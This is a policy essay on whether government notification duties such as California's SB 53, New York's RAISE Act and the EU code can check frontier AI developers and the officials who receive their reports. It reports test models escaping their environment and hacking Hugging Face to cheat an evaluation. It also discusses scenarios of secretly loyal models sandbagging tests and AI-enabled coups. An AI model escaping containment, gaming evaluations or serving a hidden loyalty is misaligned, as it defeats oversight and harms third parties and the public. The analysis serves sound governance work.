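# Government notification duties as a check on AI developers, and their weakness when governments benefit

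## How telling a government could restrain an AI developer's leaders

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A notification duty requires such a company to tell a government body about a dangerous capability, an incident, or a model it uses internally. Some of these duties are binding and carry fines, while others are voluntary commitments that depend on the company keeping its word. The recipient is the office or official the company reports to.

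In the United States, notification duties are recent and uneven. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws that include incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, examines these laws. Reuters reporters Merken and Scarcella found no federal system that generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behavior when they discover it (*Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026). A company that sees alarming behavior in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless the event also exposes personal data, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers an industry-specific rule. After a run of cases in which AI agents escaped their test environments, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports had proven insufficient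 and called for mandatory incident reporting, backed by investigations and a government able to respond.

Most of this debate concerns accidents and misuse by outsiders. It is harder to say whether reporting to a government can also restrain the people who run the company, especially if the officials who read the report stand to gain from what it describes.

### What the company reports

A capability notification reports what a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it to cause harm. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an American early-warning system, took its working definition from a 2023 executive order covering abilities that help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that let a model evade human control through deception. Under the proposal, a developer or outside researcher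 reports such an ability to a government coordinator, who passes noteworthy reports to agencies that can prepare a defense, to give them time before the information becomes public. A House bill of June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

An incident notification reports an event. Among such events, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists deaths and serious injuries, damage to critical infrastructure, environmental harm and cybersecurity incidents, as well as near misses, which are events that caused no reportable harm but could easily have done so. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents." It is not obvious where to draw the line between events that should be reported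 and those that need not be. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The department processed none of them, and the company reported the episode itself, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

A notification duty could also cover internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defined as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) uses a wider definition that also includes released models that staff run with enhanced capabilities, broader access or weaker safety filters. The wider definition seems better here, because a company's leaders could have an unfiltered copy of a product that everyone else uses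 in restricted form. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that companies describe the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance.

Incident reports are probably the least useful of these notifications for preventing abuse by leaders. An incident usually means that a model malfunctioned or that an outsider misused it. A model that helps its owners gain illegitimate power may work exactly as they intended, so the company's logs may show nothing that looks like a failure.

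### Disclosure, licensing and audit

Public disclosure makes information available to everyone. US securities rules, for instance, require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. A notification goes to a chosen recipient, so it can include secrets that no company should publish, such as the details of a new method of attack, but outsiders cannot see whether the recipient did anything in response.

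Licensing makes a developer wait for permission. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, for example, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Conner (2026) argued in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration already runs a de facto licensing system under a framework it had not published. A developer that only has to notify the government can proceed unless someone stops it, so government silence has the same effect as consent.

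A notification gives the recipient the company's own account, while an audit tests whether that account is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. Only at the highest level, which they judged not yet feasible in January 2026, could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. Notification and audits can work together, and many proposals include both.

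### The case for reporting

Kolt and colleagues, who came from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, gave an early and systematic account of what reporting is for. First, it would make companies and officials aware of risks, since neither can guard against failures they have never heard of. Kolt and colleagues also expected reporting to give careless companies more reason to spend on safety, because outside experts could check their safety claims. A duty to report test results could also deter developers from speeding up at safety's expense. Finally, officials who learn of a new cyber or biological capability through reports could propose further tests or controls, and could write rules that fit the technology. Kolt and colleagues note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act failed to address general-purpose foundation models at all.

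These claims rest mostly on analogy. Kolt and colleagues pointed to aviation, health care and finance, where reporting is long established, but offered no measurement of how AI developers respond to it. They also conceded that a company that must hand over its test results may decide to test less.

They wrote that a government recipient needs information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence, meaning the motivation to respond systematically and impartially. Their remedies include legal protection for companies that report, money for agencies, and penalties for misreporting. They would also share information on risks and incidents with independent experts and other participating developers, but give details of training only to government. They offered much less for cases where a competent, well-funded official prefers not to act.

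### Power grabs by executives, officials or both

That case becomes serious when the thing to report is a power grab, an attempt by a small group to gain control over a state or society by illegitimate means. A developer's leaders might attempt one with models that outsiders do not know exist. A president or general with privileged access to the same models might also attempt one, as might executives and officials acting together. Stix and colleagues named undetected accumulation of power as one of two core threats from internal deployment, along with loss of control over the AI itself.

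*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, identifies three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where AI systems obey one person. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants who may refuse an order, but a leader who replaced them with such systems would no longer need them. The second is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for somebody else, most plausibly an executive of the company that built it. Each generation of such systems could plant the same loyalty in the next. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking that nobody else can match. The factors reinforce one another, since a chief executive with exclusive access could insert loyalties too subtle for others to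 find. Forethought stressed that all three required AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and that both kinds of loyalty matter most once governments and armies rely on AI.

No coup of this kind has happened, but these scenarios show what a notification would have to reveal and why whoever receives it might be the wrong person to tell.

### Five conditions

A notification leads to restraint only if the event is reportable, the firm reports it truthfully and in time, and the government understands the report, has the power to act on it, and wants to act.

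What a developer must report depends on how the rules are worded. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that rules name the exact capabilities developers must report and the tests that would detect them, with a significant buffer between the level that triggers a report and the level that triggers a pause. Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* complained of loose definitions. The proposal warns that vague rules may lead companies to flood the government with reports to avoid liability, or to withhold reports for fear that legal protections will not apply.

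Truthful reporting is harder to ensure through the wording of a rule. Companies may misreport by accident or on purpose. Forethought suggests that a model secretly loyal to the company's leaders could deliberately underperform on tests if they told it to, leading honest employees to sign a false report. Reports also need to be prompt, because companies use models internally for months before release. If AI research accelerates, a report that arrives a few months late may describe a model the company has already surpassed.

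The recipient needs understanding, power and willingness, which correspond closely to the competence, authority and independence that Kolt and colleagues asked for. An agency may have excellent engineers but no legal means to halt a project, or it may have sweeping powers but not understand why a result on a hacking test should worry it.

A worked example shows how quickly the conditions erode one another. The figures are illustrative and come from no data.

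| Condition | Illustrative chance | Chance that all conditions so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| The event is reportable | 0.8 | 80% |
| The firm reports it truthfully and in time | 0.7 | 56% |
| The recipient understands it | 0.6 | 34% |
| The recipient has power to act | 0.7 | 24% |
| The recipient wants to act | 0.8 | 19% |

Each of the five conditions is more likely than not to hold, yet the report leads to action about 19% of the time. If the recipient were colluding with the company, and its chance of wanting to act fell from 0.8 to 0.05, the chance of action would drop to about 1%. Even if the other four conditions were certain to hold, that chance would be no higher than 5%.

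Multiplying the figures is a simplification, valid only if each one is the chance that a condition holds given that the earlier ones do. In practice the conditions influence one another. Executives with something to hide are more likely to misreport when a report matters most, and executives who trust a friendly official may report candidly, to no effect. Action also comes in degrees, from a polite letter to a halted training run. Five reports at 19% each would give about a 65% chance that at least one led to action only if their failures were independent, which they would not be if the same compromised official read all five.

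A duty to report may also deter a company's leaders before anyone acts on a report. Forethought argues that many people who might seize power would consider it only if an easy chance came their way, and a duty to report makes a secret advantage harder to keep. This effect could be larger than one would infer from the 19%. But if the leaders believe that the recipient is on their side, the duty will deter them little, except that a report leaves a record for a later official, court or legislature to find.

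### Three failures of the recipient

Incapacity is the most familiar failure. An honest official may want to act but be unable to interpret the report or have no authority to respond. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found that no US agency was clearly responsible for certain emerging risks, such as autonomous or deceptive models, so a report about one might reach nobody whose job was to respond. Staff, money and legislation can fix this. In the worked example, ensuring that the recipient understands the report and has the power to act would raise the chance of action from 19% to about 45%, but only from about 1% to about 3% if the recipient is colluding.

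Collusion is cooperation between a developer and officials to hide or exploit what a notification should have exposed. The officials understand the notification well and may have all the power they need to act on it. The company can offer them models and expertise, and they can offer contracts, permissions and protection from scrutiny. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials could use such control to grant favors, though having it is not evidence of collusion. A notification can also make a bargain easier, because officials learn from it what the company has.

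An official may also want to use the AI against domestic checks on power, such as courts, legislatures and the press. Unlike collusion, this does not require the developer's agreement, and the developer may have reported the capability in good faith. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes how AI in the executive branch could weaken those checks. Obedient systems would not refuse an unlawful order, and would not leak to reporters as the employees behind the Pentagon Papers and the Abu Ghraib disclosures did. They could also finish an operation before a judge could forbid it. Congress is poorly placed to find out because, as *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) points out, the executive controls access to the intelligence that lawmakers need to oversee it.

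O'Keefe and colleagues do not oppose government use of AI, and some of them would like a great deal of it. Officials have ordinary reasons to want a powerful model, such as national defense, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether a request was made for those reasons or for worse ones. The independence of whoever receives a developer's notifications therefore matters before there is any sign of wrongdoing. In November 2026, PBS News carried a report, *AP sources* (2026), that staff at the federal AI testing center, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting may simply speed up coordination, but it also gives political officials an early view of what the center learns and leaves less of a paper trail than formal reporting would.

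## California's incident law and the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face

A notification duty can fail before any official has to decide what to do. This happened in the first serious test of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and state officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

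### Who must report, and when

The incident duty applies to any "frontier developer." The act's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

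A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovery. The incident section does not require a developer to look for incidents, although large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they identify them.

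The report can be very brief. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The act does not require logs, causes or corrective steps. The public may also submit reports, but the office is required to review only those from developers.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a failure to report. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million cutoff and a much smaller share for the leading labs. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that crosses the computing threshold must report incidents but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't.

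### The breach, clause by clause

Two models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share open-source models and data (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). OpenAI itself disclosed the breach, and within days Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

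The act's definition of a critical safety incident has four clauses, and an event that satisfies any one of them is reportable.

**Access to model weights.** This clause covers unauthorized access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, if death or bodily injury results. It is mainly about theft of a model, but at Hugging Face models carried out the intrusion, and no account of the breach mentions an injury. The clause would not apply if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, or an executive took a private copy without permission, unless someone was killed or injured as a result.

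**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. The breach fits two of those descriptions almost exactly, but nothing suggests that the damage was close to the required size, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

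The act does not define "loss of control". On an ordinary reading, OpenAI did lose control of its models, but the clause applies only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury.

The **deception clause** applies only when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk." It is the only clause that could cover a near miss, because the others all require actual harm.

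The state's conclusion seems less obvious on deception than on the other three. Models that leave a test environment have gotten around their developer's controls, and OpenAI presumably did not design its test to produce a break-in at another company. But defeating a security control is not necessarily the same as deceiving anyone, and it is unclear how an official would measure an increase in catastrophic risk. Because the developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies, this ambiguity is likely to lead to fewer reports.

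The 24-hour deadline does not fill the gap, because it applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. An escaped model that might injure someone tomorrow but has injured nobody yet would have to satisfy the deception clause before that deadline applied.

### Why the threshold is so high

Scott Wiener, the state senator from San Francisco who wrote SB 53, had tried to pass a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53. Legislators then weakened SB 53 before passing it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from the final days of the session, lists changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators limited some categories of incident to events that actually result in harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1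 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and several other trade associations wanted further amendments. OpenAI lobbied against the bill, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

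The effect of the edits is still visible in the final act, whose whistleblower provisions use a separate definition of a critical safety incident. That definition includes unauthorized access to a model's weights that damages property, even if nobody is injured. It helps determine which employees the law protects but does not affect what the company must report.

Pho reported that after the breach, Wiener said Newsom had made a mistake in choosing the narrower law over the original bill, SB 1047. The breach supports Wiener on the definition of an incident, but it does not settle whether SB 1047 was the better bill overall, since it also included requirements, such as a means of shutting models down, that raise separate questions of cost and feasibility.

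The most developed defense of a light law comes from *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on SB 53's implementation from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, but that waiting may leave the public unprotected. SB 53 responds by letting companies, which hold most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices, while requiring them to disclose evidence that officials can check. Legislators can use that evidence to write later laws. The legislature also wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

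This is a reasonable case for not writing detailed safety methods into a statute, but a weaker defense of the incident threshold. If the law is meant to collect evidence, a break-in by an uncontrolled model is among the most useful incidents it could cover, and a four-item report would take OpenAI very little effort. Ziosi and colleagues appear to accept much of this. They call SB 53 a first step and write that California will need to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents.

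A better argument for the threshold is that deaths and large losses are easy to recognize, while a vague duty to report near misses could produce many trivial reports. A legislature could avoid this problem by naming specific events, such as a model entering a third party's systems without authorization.

### Attempts to widen the law

OpenAI proposed something close to this on August 21, 2026. According to Constantin, it was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. It asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potentially serious incidents. It defined such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

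The request for monitoring matters because SB 53's deadlines begin only when a company discovers an incident. Constantin reported that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before they reached Hugging Face. A company that does not monitor its models closely may not discover incidents that it would otherwise have to report.

Extending the law to models under evaluation would have made less difference than it seems, because the existing definition already includes unreleased models and the reporting form must cover internal use. The extension would close a gap for models partway through training, which might not yet have crossed the computing threshold. But the Hugging Face breach went unreported to California because of the harm thresholds, so the new category of incident, not the extension, would have changed the outcome. OpenAI's wording covers only harm to third parties, so it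 would exclude a case where a model took over OpenAI's own systems or helped an executive do so.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to ask. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, suggested that large companies could absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than their competitors. OpenAI has said its own security improvements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." A self-interested proposal can still be good, and a narrow reporting duty would probably burden rivals much less than the security requirements.

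On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by mid-November, including an expansion of reportable events to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting proposals on November 18. Beyond reporting, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training as well as after release, and gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

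None of this had become law by late November, and the incident definition remained as it was in July. Newsom, who had less than six weeks left in his term, said he was "ready to go" but wanted legislative leaders to agree before he called a special session, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). He had already signed two related bills, one on organizations that verify AI safety and another creating a registry of AI auditors.

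### The Office of Emergency Services

If OpenAI had been obliged to report, its report would have gone to an office that mainly handles wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. *Building Resilience* (2023), a Senate Governmental Organization Committee background paper on wildfires, calls the office the state's "leadership hub during all major emergencies."

The office does have some relevant experience, since it houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which gathers intelligence on threats and helps operators of critical infrastructure respond to attacks. The Governor of California (2026) announced an AI-focused defense program at the center in August. These skills would help the victim of a break-in, but it takes different skills to judge whether a developer has understood why its model escaped, or whether its next model is likely to escape too.

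Outsiders can't easily tell how much expertise of this second kind the office has. SB 53 sets no staffing level and requires no technical qualifications. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined the office, which is encouraging but is little evidence of the office's overall capacity. The labs recruit from the same small group of people. Ziosi and colleagues list one co-author who has moved to Anthropic and an adviser who has moved to OpenAI.

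The office's lack of power is much clearer. Under AGORA's text of the act, it must review developers' reports and may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 it must also publish an annual summary without company names. The act does not authorize the office to demand records, interview employees, inspect a model or halt a training run. The Attorney General can seek a financial penalty for a violation, but a developer that reports an incident on time has complied with the incident duty, however serious the incident was. Prosecutors could still use other laws, such as those against hacking, but the report would give them no new powers.

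The office is also part of the governor's administration. California voters elect the Attorney General separately, which provides a partial check. Either office may send a report to the Legislature, but neither has to. State officials probably have fewer reasons than federal ones to want a dangerous capability for themselves, since they run no intelligence agencies or foreign wars, but they do have reasons to stay on good terms with some of the state's most valuable companies. There is no evidence that such considerations affected the Hugging Face decision, which the wording of the statute largely explains.

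Several provisions also defer to the federal government. The office may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's, and developers can then comply by following the federal rule, even if it doesn't require a report to the state. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer, and "lawful activity of the federal government" does not count as a source of catastrophic risk. These provisions avoid duplication and legal conflict, but they also make California least likely to receive a report when a developer is working for the federal government.

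### The Midas Project's allegation

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The allegation concerns the law's requirement that each large developer publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's framework, published in May, committed it to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign a tier from one to three for each kind. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the documents for three releases, including GPT-6 Astra.

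OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and it said the May document explained how its practices aligned with legal requirements. Under the older policy, OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, that policy has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face breach had just demonstrated.

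The allegation looks plausible on the published facts. SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it has published, and doing similar work under another document may not satisfy that requirement. A court might still accept OpenAI's reading, particularly if the two documents refer to each other. Nolan and Forlini mention no action by the Attorney General, who could have been investigating privately. If a court counted one violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

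The Midas Project could make its case because both the framework and the model documents were public. An outside group could not do the same with incident reports, because they are exempt from the state's public records law. If a developer sent the Office of Emergency Services an incomplete account of an incident, the omission might be discovered only if a whistleblower reported it.

### The conditions that failed

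California's notification duty failed in the Hugging Face case because the law did not make the breach reportable. OpenAI told the public, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that it also told EU authorities, so there is no sign that it tried to hide the breach from California. Its candor is weak evidence of how a company would treat an event that outsiders could not discover. The case also did not test whether the officials receiving a report would understand it and be willing to act on it.

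Even with a wider definition, the recipient of the report would have had no power to act on it. California would have to change both the definition and the state's powers, as Newsom's November proposals would. If officials had shutdown authority, their independence would matter much more, because they could use that authority selectively or agree not to use it.

California learned of the breach from OpenAI's public disclosure, and the publicity led to Newsom's order and the November proposals. After finding that Astra had crossed a critical threshold for cyber capability, OpenAI also paused some internal work on the model until it could strengthen its security. No California notification duty forced OpenAI to disclose the breach or pause the work.

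Even the broader category that Newsom requested, loss-of-control incidents, would probably not cover a power grab by a developer's leaders. A model that carries out an executive's instructions is under control. If it deceives the company's board or auditors for that executive, the company could argue that the model has not deceived "the frontier developer". A cyberattack that the executive supervises has human oversight, so it doesn't fit the act's description of an autonomous attack. Unless the power grab caused mass casualties or enormous property damage in one of the listed ways, the developer could plausibly conclude that it had nothing to report.

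## Reports on models used only inside the company

A company's leaders can most easily misuse a model that nobody outside knows about. Customers, critics and competitors may notice something wrong with a released model, but they don't see one used only inside the company, so officials learn about it only from the company or from an employee who speaks up. California, New York and the European Union have each written duties that cover such models, separate from their rules on incidents.

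### An executive with the strongest model

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and Stix and colleagues expect companies never to release some future systems. A system that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to a company if used internally than if sold, and keeping it private also keeps it from competitors. Access could extend to the whole company, to a few teams, or only to the chief executive, excluding even the board. Restricting access reduces the risk of leaks, but it also leaves fewer people in a position to object.

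In one scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model. They may intend from the start to gain power, or they may drift into it from ordinary business. The model writes persuasive material, finds psychological weaknesses to exploit and plans complex schemes. Doing this with human staff would take many people, and they would leave a paper trail. If the armed forces had come to depend on advanced AI, the group might go as far as a coup, using hidden loyalties or cyberattacks to take over automated military systems.

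The scenario is hypothetical. Its last stage assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in persuasion, military command and hacking, but the early stages would require much less capable AI.

Internal models may also lack the restrictions that customers encounter. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. Staff may also be able to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request, and tell the model to serve their own interests. Stix and colleagues cite reports from early 2025 that the prompt for xAI's Grok 3 at one point told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Outsiders could question Grok and compare its answers because it was a public product, but they could not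 do so with an internal model.

### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of whether their own use of their models could lead to a catastrophe. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The act sets no minimum content for these assessments, so in practice the company decides what to assess when it writes its safety framework. Catastrophic risk has the same narrow meaning here as in the incident rules.

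The framework must also describe how the company manages risks from internal use and how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized transfer, including by insiders. The developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to a third party.

Legislators removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosures late in the 2025 session, according to the California State Assembly analysis of the bill. Summaries of these assessments are now confidential, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The act's provisions on reviewing incident reports and sharing them with other officials do not mention these summaries. An alarming summary could therefore reach only a few officials, who would have no duty to read it.

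New York's RAISE Act will impose an almost identical duty from January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office that receives the summaries, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, will have somewhat more control. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, developers need the office's agreement to report on any schedule other than a quarterly one. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the department can also write rules that require additional reporting, so it could probably ask for more detail on internal use without a new statute.

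Companies may sign the EU's Code of Practice as a way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework that should cover models in development and in use as well as those on the market, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, but it describes the company's processes only at a high level. They give more detail in a Model Report, which they send to the EU's AI Office before placing a model on the market (BCLP, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and three co-authors, notes that this report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing other models. This is closer to what an overseer of executives would want than anything in the American laws, but the AI Office may receive it only when the company is about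 to release the model.

### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper examined these rules, along with a proposed federal law, and found three gaps that could let internal models escape oversight.

California and New York both require a company's framework to cover the review of risks and safeguards before the company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. It could mean hours of use, the number of users, or how much the company relies on the results. This ambiguity especially helps a company's leader. If the test is the number of users, five people who consult a model all day on the company's most sensitive decisions may not count as extensive use.

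Rules designed for product releases assume that a model stays much the same between assessments. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company writes the reporting criteria, so it can treat each change as too small to report.

A calculation by Stix and colleagues suggests how much could change between reports. They take an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, meaning that the same performance requires a third of the computing power, and suppose that AI systems doing research triple that rate to ninefold. A year's normal progress would then take six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. By the same formula, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 1.7 over one quarter (9^0.25), compared with 1.3 at the normal rate. If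 the assumed speedup is roughly right, a quarterly report would still be useful, but a company that chose an annual schedule under SB 53 could be describing a model built when algorithms were one-ninth as efficient.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let federal officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would have to know which developer to ask. Kwon and Casper observe that a company could run a powerful internal system for years undetected unless an employee exposed it or the company released it.

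One possible remedy is to base reporting duties on what a system does, such as whether it performs work the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. The safeguards test would cover an executive's unfiltered model even if it had only one user, but officials would still depend on the company to admit that the safeguards were gone. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to verify, but a small group of users could stay below it.

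### What a fuller report would contain

Charnock and his co-authors give the most detailed list of what a report on internal models should include. They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of a model changes significantly, and sort the contents into four categories.

**Capabilities** covers how internal models relate to public ones, how far they surpass them in areas such as hacking, how they score on tests of AI research skill, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to them. **Usage** covers the models' tasks, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Under **safety mitigations**, the company would describe its monitoring and other safeguards, its attempts to defeat them, and the models' scores on tests for misaligned behavior. **Governance** includes prohibited uses,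 rules for staff, responses to worrying behavior, and the approximate number and seniority of people with access.

Information about who has access to a model is the part of the report most likely to expose misuse by company leaders. If a company reported that its most capable model had only four users, all of them senior, an official would have reason to ask what they were using it for. The figure on human review matters because an executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in the next model would probably have to change its training without an independent expert noticing.

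Reports on computing power would be less informative in the form proposed because they would give a single figure for all internal models. If those models used 60% of internal computing and an executive's private project used another 0.5%, the reported share would rise only to 60.5%. A breakdown by project or user group would be much more informative.

The list doesn't cover who may remove a model's safeguards or edit its system prompt, or whether anyone independent reads the logs of how executives use the model. It does include which safeguards exist, but a company could report those truthfully while its chief executive had permission to switch them off. Access is also missing from the four items that Charnock and colleagues would put first if companies resisted the full list: the behaviors the company monitors, the gap between internal and public capabilities, the safeguards in place, and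 human review of training changes. That choice makes sense for a paper mainly about models that misbehave, but someone worried about executives would put access first.

### A chief executive's reserved model

Suppose a large American developer finishes a model in January and does not release it. The chief executive restricts access to herself, two aides and an engineer, who removes the model's safety filters. They use it to choose which political candidates to support, predict how particular legislators will respond to pressure, and write messages for small groups of voters. The model does no hacking and causes no injuries. Assume that New York's law is in force and applies to the model, and that the company has signed the EU code.

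| Duty | What the company would have to disclose | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 internal-use summary | A confidential summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment that covers the model | The four users and the political purpose |
| SB 53 published framework | Its general approach to internal risks and to the security of unreleased models | The existence of this model |
| SB 53 public report on a model | Nothing until a third party receives the model | Everything |
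| SB 53 incident report | Nothing, because no qualifying incident has happened | Everything |
| RAISE summary and disclosure statement | A similar confidential summary, plus company contacts and major owners | Who uses the model and why |
| EU safety framework | A high-level account of how it manages risks across its models | The details of this model and its use |
| EU Model Report | Past and expected uses, if the company places the model on the market | Probably everything while the model stays internal |

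The company could meet every American duty in the table without lying. An honest assessor might conclude that election advice is very unlikely to kill more than 50 people or destroy a billion dollars of property, and the company would then report a low risk in its summary. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but leaving out a political project probably wouldn't count. A careful assessment should, however, mention the missing filters, because their absence could make the model more useful to someone building a weapon, but nothing guarantees that the summary would mention them.

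The company would have to disclose more if some of the facts were different. If the chief executive let a candidate's campaign use the model, the campaign would be a third party and the company would have to publish a report on the model. Passing along the model's advice would not trigger this duty. If the company later sold the model in Europe, its Model Report would have to describe past uses, though a phrase such as "strategic planning" might be enough.

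European law might also apply to the model sooner. Kwon and Casper cite a recital in the AI Act that counts a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. They think the act would therefore cover most working internal models. The recital could arguably trigger the Model Report too, but they treat that report as unavailable for models that stay internal, and the boundaries remain untested.

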